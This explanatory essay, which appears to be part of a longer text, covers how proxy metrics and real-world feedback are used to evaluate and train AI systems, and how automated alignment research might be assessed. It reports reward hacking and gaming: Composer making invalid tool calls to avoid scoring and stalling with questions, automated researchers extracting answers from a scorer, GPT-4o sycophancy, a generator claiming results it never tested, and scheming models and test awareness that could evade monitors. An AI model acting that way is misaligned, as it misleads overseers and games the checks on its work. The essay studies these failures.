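Companies that run websites and apps have much more experience of predicting late results from early ones, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely turn out to be harmful later. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the same metric.

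This is consistent with the job-training study, because the workshop participants mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run result. By that standard the short-run employment figures also did well, since they correctly showed that the programme helped. But they were badly wrong about how much it helped, which matters to anyone weighing its benefits against its cost.

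Even high agreement on decisions can be misleading when most changes have no detectable effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed were worth launching.

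The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list often involve quality. Facebook removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, and they spent less time on the service at first but more after a year.

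Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. One workshop participant described a company that finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, activity that day rises but no longer predicts later activity as it did before. The participants concluded that there is no substitute for long experiments, and recommended running at least a few to check any surrogate. Most of this evidence concerns small changes to websites and apps. A culture document works more slowly and affects more of what people do, so anyone judging one by early results has even more reason to follow some companies for several years.

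### Measuring the objective badly, and measuring something else

A downstream quantity can be a poor measure of the right objective. In the arrhythmia trial, everyone wanted patients to live, but suppressing extra heartbeats turned out to be a poor guide to survival. Only counting deaths revealed this, and more data on suppression would not have helped. Profit in a trial with 100 companies is a poor guide for a different reason, which is that noise hides the effect, and adding more companies would fix that.

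A quantity can also be measured perfectly and still differ from the objective. Suppose a company has 100 employees, a wage bill of $5 million and a profit of $2.5 million. A culture document that improves how people work together raises profit by 0.5%, or $12,500. Another document praises dedication so heavily that people feel they have to stay late without pay. If everyone adds six unpaid minutes to a 40-hour week, the company gets 0.25% more labour for free, which is also worth $12,500. If they add an hour, the gain is $125,000, and judged by profit, the exploitative document looks ten times better than the helpful one.

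A larger or longer trial would only make this ranking more certain. Griffin describes a similar gap as one between "getting what you can measure, or getting what you want". One way to check for it is to suppose the quantity could be measured exactly, over any length of time, and ask whether the people involved would accept whatever output scored highest. If they would object to a document that raised profit through unpaid work, profit alone is not their objective. More data on profit can't show this, because the objection is about what they value.

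The right quantity may differ from person to person. For an owner who cares only about profit, it is profit, even if the staff disagree. Everyone else needs to measure unpaid hours too and reject any document that increases them, however much profit it brings. An official timesheet probably won't show those hours, so an anonymous survey would be a better source.

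## Training on what happens after deployment

A culture document may take years to affect profit, but some outputs have effects within minutes. A programmer keeps or deletes an AI system's edit, and someone using a chatbot clicks thumbs-up or complains. Developers have started to train models with rewards based on these reactions. Researchers have also trained models on slower outcomes, mostly using past events and papers.

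### Code suggestions that programmers accept

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

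0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the policy does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%.

The training update needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Rolling one out and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

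Acceptance rate doesn't measure how useful a suggestion was. Programmers will nearly always accept a closing bracket, but it saves them only one keystroke. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on acceptance rates can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, which rose by 20% with its new model. But rewarding length also causes problems. An early version of the model wrote overlong completions full of comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary comments.

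### Cursor's real-time training of Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a user. Its main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. A simulation can reproduce the user's computer quite well, but not the user. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage that uses real sessions. It repeats a cycle:

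1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. A training algorithm updates the model.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If there are no significant regressions, the new version goes to users.

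The cycle takes about five hours. Most users respond to an edit within an hour, so the rewards apply to a model almost identical to the one Cursor is updating. The rewards are noisy, and training needs large batches of them to make progress.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one version or another:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
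| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The post gives no starting rates or margins of error. If 8% of responses had originally drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate to 7.75%. Detecting that fall would take about 190,000 responses per version, by the same formula that gave 12,800 companies for the culture-document trial. A popular code editor can collect that many responses quickly. Both measures can still miss failures, since an edit may persist because nobody checked it, and a disappointed user may leave without complaining.

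Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so training made failed attempts less likely only when their calls were valid. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding these examples can also make a model look better than it is. If Composer tried 100 hard tasks and solved 20, its success rate would be 20%. If it instead made broken calls on 60 of the 80 tasks it failed, and those examples were discarded, its success rate would appear to be 20 out of 40, or 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. The team does not explain in the post how it noticed the problem.

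In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward included no incentive to stop asking and start editing. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. Tab deliberately received zero reward for doing nothing, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. But a Composer user has asked for work, so doing nothing fails the user, and the reward didn't account for that.

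Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This applies only to failures that users notice and that reach Cursor's data. A user may answer a needless question without complaint, and may not discover a security flaw for months.

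### Thumbs-up, hearts and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

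A small change in reward weights can reverse which response a model learns to prefer. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 3 points lower on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, the honest answer is ahead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is behind by 0.2.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

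A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the launch, because it would have measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but a user could be satisfied with a flattering assistant for a long time.

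OpenAI changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, so its account can't isolate the effect of the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, varied only the weight on user approval. The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to a response from the Meta AI chatbot as the signal of approval. Only about 0.1% of responses get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

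Researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained with the heart reward, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight.

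Han and colleagues also found that optimising too much for hearts led the model to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye is an easy way to get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return the following week. But the correlation doesn't show that a model that collects more hearts will bring more people back.

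### Forecasts scored when events resolve

A forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen, and later the world supplies the answer y, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. The *Brier score* is (p − y)², so lower is better. If the true chance is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so reporting p = q is the best strategy. For an event with a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30. The forecaster also usually can't influence the event.

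Waiting for events makes training slow, so most studies use past events and hide later information from the model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecasts of seven runs had an average Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training (lower is better). Market prices scored 0.151, so training closed about 39% of the gap between the model and the market.

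Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 events using a logarithmic score, which also rewards honest probabilities. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. The starting model was hardly better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Training also halved the model's *calibration error*, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

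In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about events that had not happened yet. Each evening their system posed 500 questions that should resolve by the next day, and the following evening it collected the answers and updated the model. Three small models generally improved over eight days. On average, the system discarded 35.65% of questions because it could not find their answers on schedule, so the training data left out events with delayed or missing reports. The models could also look up prediction-market prices, so part of the improvement may have come from copying other people's forecasts.

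Although the score rewards honesty, the training algorithm can still encourage overconfidence. The widely used GRPO algorithm usually divides the differences in reward between attempts at the same question by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and two attempts forecast 85% and 95%. The higher forecast scores 0.02 better if the event happens and 0.18 worse if it doesn't. These differences balance out on average, since 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.18. But dividing by the standard deviation makes them the same size, so training pushes the policy towards certainty because the higher forecast scores better nine times out of ten.

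Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw this with standard GRPO, where 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, some of them exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut this share to 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They added penalties for both, which reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) also reports that rewards that should in principle produce calibrated forecasters instead make calibration worse.

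Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, removed the division when they trained a model to search for news as well as make forecasts. They used 1,028 events, asking about most of them on several dates. On questions with two or more possible answers, the model's accuracy, meaning how often the answer it rated most likely was right, rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, but this version of the score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so it is not comparable with the Brier scores above. Restoring the division made the probabilities worse but left accuracy about the same, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

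Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles to find out where the improvement came from. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Articles the trained model found improved other readers' scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

Forecast scores don't measure whether a question was worth asking or whether the reasoning was sound. They also favour questions with quick, clear answers. A model that accurately predicts a company's profit may not have learned to write a culture document that increases it.

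### Research ideas scored by citations

Research can be judged by the citations it later receives, but a new idea can't receive any until someone carries it out and publishes the result. Researchers therefore train a reward model on old papers and use its predictions to score new ideas.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. Its gains carried over to papers published after the training period and to peer-review scores.

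A smaller judge then supplied rewards for an idea generator. For each of 4,000 starting papers, the generator proposed several follow-up ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat. Three language models later compared the 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas with those it had produced before training, and preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. When the same model served as judge without being trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether they would have worked or attracted citations.

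In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sorted about 100,000 computer science papers into five classes by citations per year. Their reward model put 48.0% of papers in the right class, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. After the idea generator was trained with this reward, a majority of three model judges called 51.66% of its ideas impactful, up from 30.66%. But the judges disagreed widely, with individual approval rates ranging from 19.9% to 81.8%.

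In one example, the trained generator produced a proposal for a system to tell real faces from fake ones. The proposal included the claim that the system achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built or tested it. The generator may have learned that such claims appear in highly cited papers.

Citations also depend on a field's size and fashions and on how visible a paper is. They can arrive late, and many researchers may cite a paper to correct its mistakes.

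### Which signals were hard to game

Resolved events were the hardest signal to game, as long as the model could not influence them. An edit that stays in the codebase is harder to fake than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to keep working with the code. But Composer could avoid attempting the edits most likely to fail. Hearts and thumbs-up were the easiest to game, since a pleasant tone can earn them even when the help is no better. Real citations would be hard for a model to fake, but the idea generators only had to score well with a reward model that predicted them.

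Trainers also have to decide how to score an attempt that produces no outcome. Discarding unresolved questions in *FutureWorld* was fairly safe because a forecaster can't stop a question from resolving. Discarding invalid examples was dangerous with Composer because it could make its own examples invalid and so avoid being scored. A forecaster can also avoid being scored by not giving a valid probability, and Han and colleagues gave such answers the lowest possible reward.

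The sizes of the gains are hard to compare. Hearts rose by 28% and persistent edits by 2.28%, but hearts were rare, and persistent edits are probably better evidence of useful work. The forecasting gains are the easiest to interpret, because the researchers tested the models on later events with known outcomes and could compare one model with a prediction market.

Several failures would have been easy to miss with the wrong measure:

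| System | Measure that looked good or stayed level | Failure | What revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer | Penalties for bad edits | Questions in place of risky edits | Monitoring of its behaviour |
| GPT-4o | Users' approval in the A/B test | Sycophancy | Expert testers' doubts, then wider use |
| Meta AI | Hearts | Less helpful and less safe responses | Separate helpfulness and safety scores |
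| Forecasting model in *AlphaBet* | Accuracy | Distorted probabilities | Brier and logarithmic scores |

The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o were the only warning in the table that came before a wide release and wasn't expressed as a number. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

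## When the real outcome cannot be observed safely

OpenAI could learn from releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o because it was able to restore the previous version within days. Some mistakes are too dangerous to learn from in this way. Releasing a very powerful AI system and seeing what it does would be the most informative test of whether it is safe, but if it did something catastrophic, the damage might be irreversible.

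### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Griffin's note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how directly feedback measures an outcome and how safe it is to collect. A drug developer can give a new drug to patients and see who recovers, but some of them may die. Testing the drug on cells in a dish harms nobody, but may not show what it will do in a patient.

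Griffin's main example is training an AI system to make money. A developer could reward it for increasing any of these:

1. the value of a virtual trading wallet
2. the value of a real trading wallet
3. the valuation of a company, by any legal means

Losses in a virtual wallet cost nothing, but a simulated market omits some effects of real trading. If the system buys $10 million of a rarely traded share, the simulation may fill the whole order at the current price, while in a real market the purchase would push the price up. A real wallet includes that effect but puts real money at risk. A company's valuation is the measure closest to what an owner wants, but using it brings legal as well as financial risks. A developer can start with the virtual wallet and move on once the results are consistently good. Even with a whole company at stake, an irresponsible owner could probably fail a few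 times and learn from each failure.

There may be no way to judge alignment research that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. The direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, and correct it after it caused a catastrophe. Asking people whether the research looks good is safe, but training on their answers rewards research for looking good.

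| Goal | Safe but indirect | In between | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make money | Virtual wallet | Real wallet | Company valuation |
| Cure a disease | Cells in a dish | Small, closely watched trial | Treating everyone who has it |
| Align a superintelligence | Tests on weaker models | Deploying slightly stronger models, if the lessons carry over | Deploying the superintelligence |

The main disagreements Griffin identifies include whether the lessons carry over and whether AI capabilities will improve gradually or in jumps. A reader of the note replied that progress has been fast but very continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Continuous progress would help, because each model would be a reasonable guide to the next. But warning signs may not grow as smoothly as capabilities, since a scheming model has a reason to behave well until it could get away with misbehaving.

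Griffin compares alignment research with research that makes AI more capable, where benchmarks give fairly safe and direct feedback. He means that measuring capabilities is usually safe, not that more capable systems are. If AI agents automate both kinds of research, capabilities research may move faster because its feedback is better, and developers could build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

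### How a safety assessment could be wrong without anyone noticing

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to align their successors. Before each new model is deployed, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the new model helps align the next one. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a scheming model. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

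The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming or sabotaging it. It has four steps:

1. Researchers can't measure the alignment of a very capable model directly, so they use proxies such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.
2. The assessment combines many results whose errors are correlated, and people may treat them as more independent than they are.
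3. The errors that survive are hard to spot. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, produce too much research to review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow.
4. The assessment can therefore be confident and wrong. In most fields later experiments would expose the error, but here the first clear sign could be a catastrophe.

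The second step can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers. In each one, the model passes a test that a non-scheming model passes 80% of the time and a scheming model 40% of the time. If the papers are independent, each halves the odds of scheming, and after ten the probability is about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models form goals. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is, a scheming model passes the tests as often as any other. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would still leave it at about 9%.

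A reviewer could try to avoid this problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses them, the reviewer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically write a small set of new papers that captures what a large body of research found. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers, and its accuracy would be the papers' score. This would give people less to read, but if the original studies shared a mistake, a good summary of them would probably repeat it.

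Bowkis and colleagues show how an assessment could fail, but don't establish how often this would happen. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, and that human research contains errors too. They give plausible reasons for claiming that automated research will be worse, but don't compare measured error rates.

### The case that much of the work can be measured

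Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it more than themselves to do that research well. The model can then work on aligning a superintelligence, so people don't have to do that themselves. They could still read and understand the model's work, because it would be human-level research in their own field.

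He also thinks that much alignment research already has usable measures. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with an auditing agent that puts it in situations that might prompt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and another model judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much more aligned between May and November 2025. Training on fairly simple data cut one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents to nearly zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

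The improvement may have come from the models learning to recognise tests. While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that caused much of this awareness. The final model recognised tests less often and also behaved better, so Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

Other developers also depend on such measures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. For research without a ready measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and revising it until it is hard to game.

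Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, is harder to score. But it is a small part of Leike's team's work, and he thinks experiments that need few resources can partly replace it. Agents could try many ideas, including ones a researcher with good taste would skip, then replicate the most interesting results several times. Replication would catch results due to luck, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

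Leike agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on much of this. He says his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and that aligning models whose actions people can't understand is still an unsolved problem. He disagrees with them mainly about whether people can build a trustworthy human-level researcher without solving that problem.

That depends on how much people can achieve by reading the research. Physicists could understand one another's papers about the aether and still share a false belief. Jacob Pfau, in a reply to Leike, also expects automated research to become harder to read. An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week may develop a sense of what is productive that it can't put into words. People would then have to follow its lead without understanding why, or give up much of the speed.

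### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on *weak-to-strong supervision*, a problem that suits Leike's approach. Researchers train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model represents people, and the strong one represents a future system more capable than they are.

The measure of success is *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

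Here "weak" is the weak teacher's score, "ceiling" is the strong model's score when it trains on the correct answers, and "result" is the strong model's score when it learns from the weak teacher. If the weak teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the result is 75, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on the correct answers.

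Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, those PGRs would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

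The agents had more resources than the researchers. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112. They could also build on the researchers' code and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. But at $22 an hour, 800 hours of this kind of work is cheap.

The agents also cheated. On a maths task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Others retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best.

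The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

The best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. That method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so its failure doesn't show that the method with 0.97 would fail too. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, but also warn that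 the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

These results support Leike's claim that agents can make fast progress on a problem with a good measure. They also support his point about readability, since the researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. The cheating is closer to what Bowkis and colleagues fear. The researchers could recognise it here because they knew what a legitimate solution looked like and could test the methods on other data.

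One reader of Leike's post objected that PGR can be calculated but probably doesn't reflect the hard problem researchers want to study. There is good reason to think so, because calculating PGR requires the correct answers, and nobody would have them for fuzzy work done by a superhuman system.

A small model's mistakes may also differ from people's. A student can often learn the underlying pattern despite a teacher's random mistakes, but if the teacher always prefers the longer response, the student may simply learn that rule. People's errors on hard-to-supervise tasks are systematic, so a method could earn a high PGR with a small model as the teacher and still fail with people as teachers.

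Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that a weak-to-strong method that worked in many fields could help train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project, but the experiment hasn't shown this yet.

### Ten measured alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, in August 2026, was closer to ordinary alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

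The score for each benchmark was

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.85, it closes 75% of the gap. This looks like PGR, but the upper limit is perfection and not what the model could learn from correct answers. For each failure, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, while making no progress on one of them gives zero. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

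The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to open-ended audits with a tool called Petri. Together, these results are better evidence of real improvement than the benchmark scores alone.

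The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to submit ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

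Another comparison is more relevant to research taste. The researchers ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, with similar results. Human guidance may add little when experiments need few resources and have a reliable score. The comparison doesn't show how much guidance would add when nobody can score the results.

The agents also tended to propose similar techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. If that technique had a flaw that the benchmarks missed, nearly all the proposals could share it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of correlation. On two other failures, though, the agents did change technique when an alternative worked better.

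In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri audits of the ten failures, and the researchers used the same kind of audit to compare the models. Anthropic's full training also covers behaviour that these audits don't measure, so the two versions may differ more than their scores do.

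A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, and a model may overlook the same things when checking work as when doing it.

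Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could test fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. They note that a new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Some failures may also appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Like Griffin, they worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

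### Testing oversight where someone knows the answer

A method for overseeing superhuman work can't be tested on superhuman work, because nobody could confirm that its verdicts were right. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal to practise alignment on existing models includes a workaround called *sandwiching*, which uses a model that is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than experts. The supervisors try to get good work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well they did.

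Suppose laypeople using a model correctly judge 60% of medical answers, and doctors correctly judge 90%. With a new oversight method, the laypeople reach 81%. The method has closed (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 70% of the gap. The researchers should also check how often the laypeople would be right if they simply believed the model. If that would also give 81%, the method has added nothing, and it could fail badly with a deceptive model.

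Finished research is another source of answers. If a study ended after a model's training data was collected, the model can't have memorised the result. Researchers could give non-experts the study's early notes and data, let them work with the model, and compare their conclusions with the study's final results. More finished studies are available for testing older models, because their training data ends earlier. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with help from agents. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count how many the second team misses.

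These tests could compare methods of scalable oversight. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a person judges the point they disagree on. If the answer depends on a long chain of deductions, one false step is enough to refute it, so the person may need to check only that step. Other methods split a task into smaller questions and combine the answers.

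A safety assessment is harder to divide up. Experts could disagree even about a smaller question, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new model. Combining the answers is also difficult. In the example of the ten papers, a judge could check every paper and find no mistakes, because the error was in treating the papers as independent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle this well. They suggest testing how much new methods help non-experts with tasks that involve correlated evidence and that experts can judge.

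A method that succeeds with laypeople and doctors might still fail on superhuman work, where nobody could recognise mistakes the way doctors can in these tests. Tasks with known answers may also be unusual. Leike's team made little progress on fuzzy tasks, and his best guess is that the ones with labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason had little effect on them. The tests can still rule out bad methods, because a method that fails when experts can check it is unlikely to work when they can't.

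### A disputed safety assessment

Developers already have to judge risks that they can't safely observe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic argues, in part, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" on two separate grounds, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" on two others, experiments with adversarial training and a review of how it trained the models. Together these could well justify "very unlikely", but only if they are independent enough. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken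 the evidence from its alignment tests and perhaps also from its experience with earlier models.

In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

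Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. METR had much more non-public data for its separate November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

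Safety assessments can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how Anthropic raised an earlier estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous use. The company took eleven months to notice the gap.

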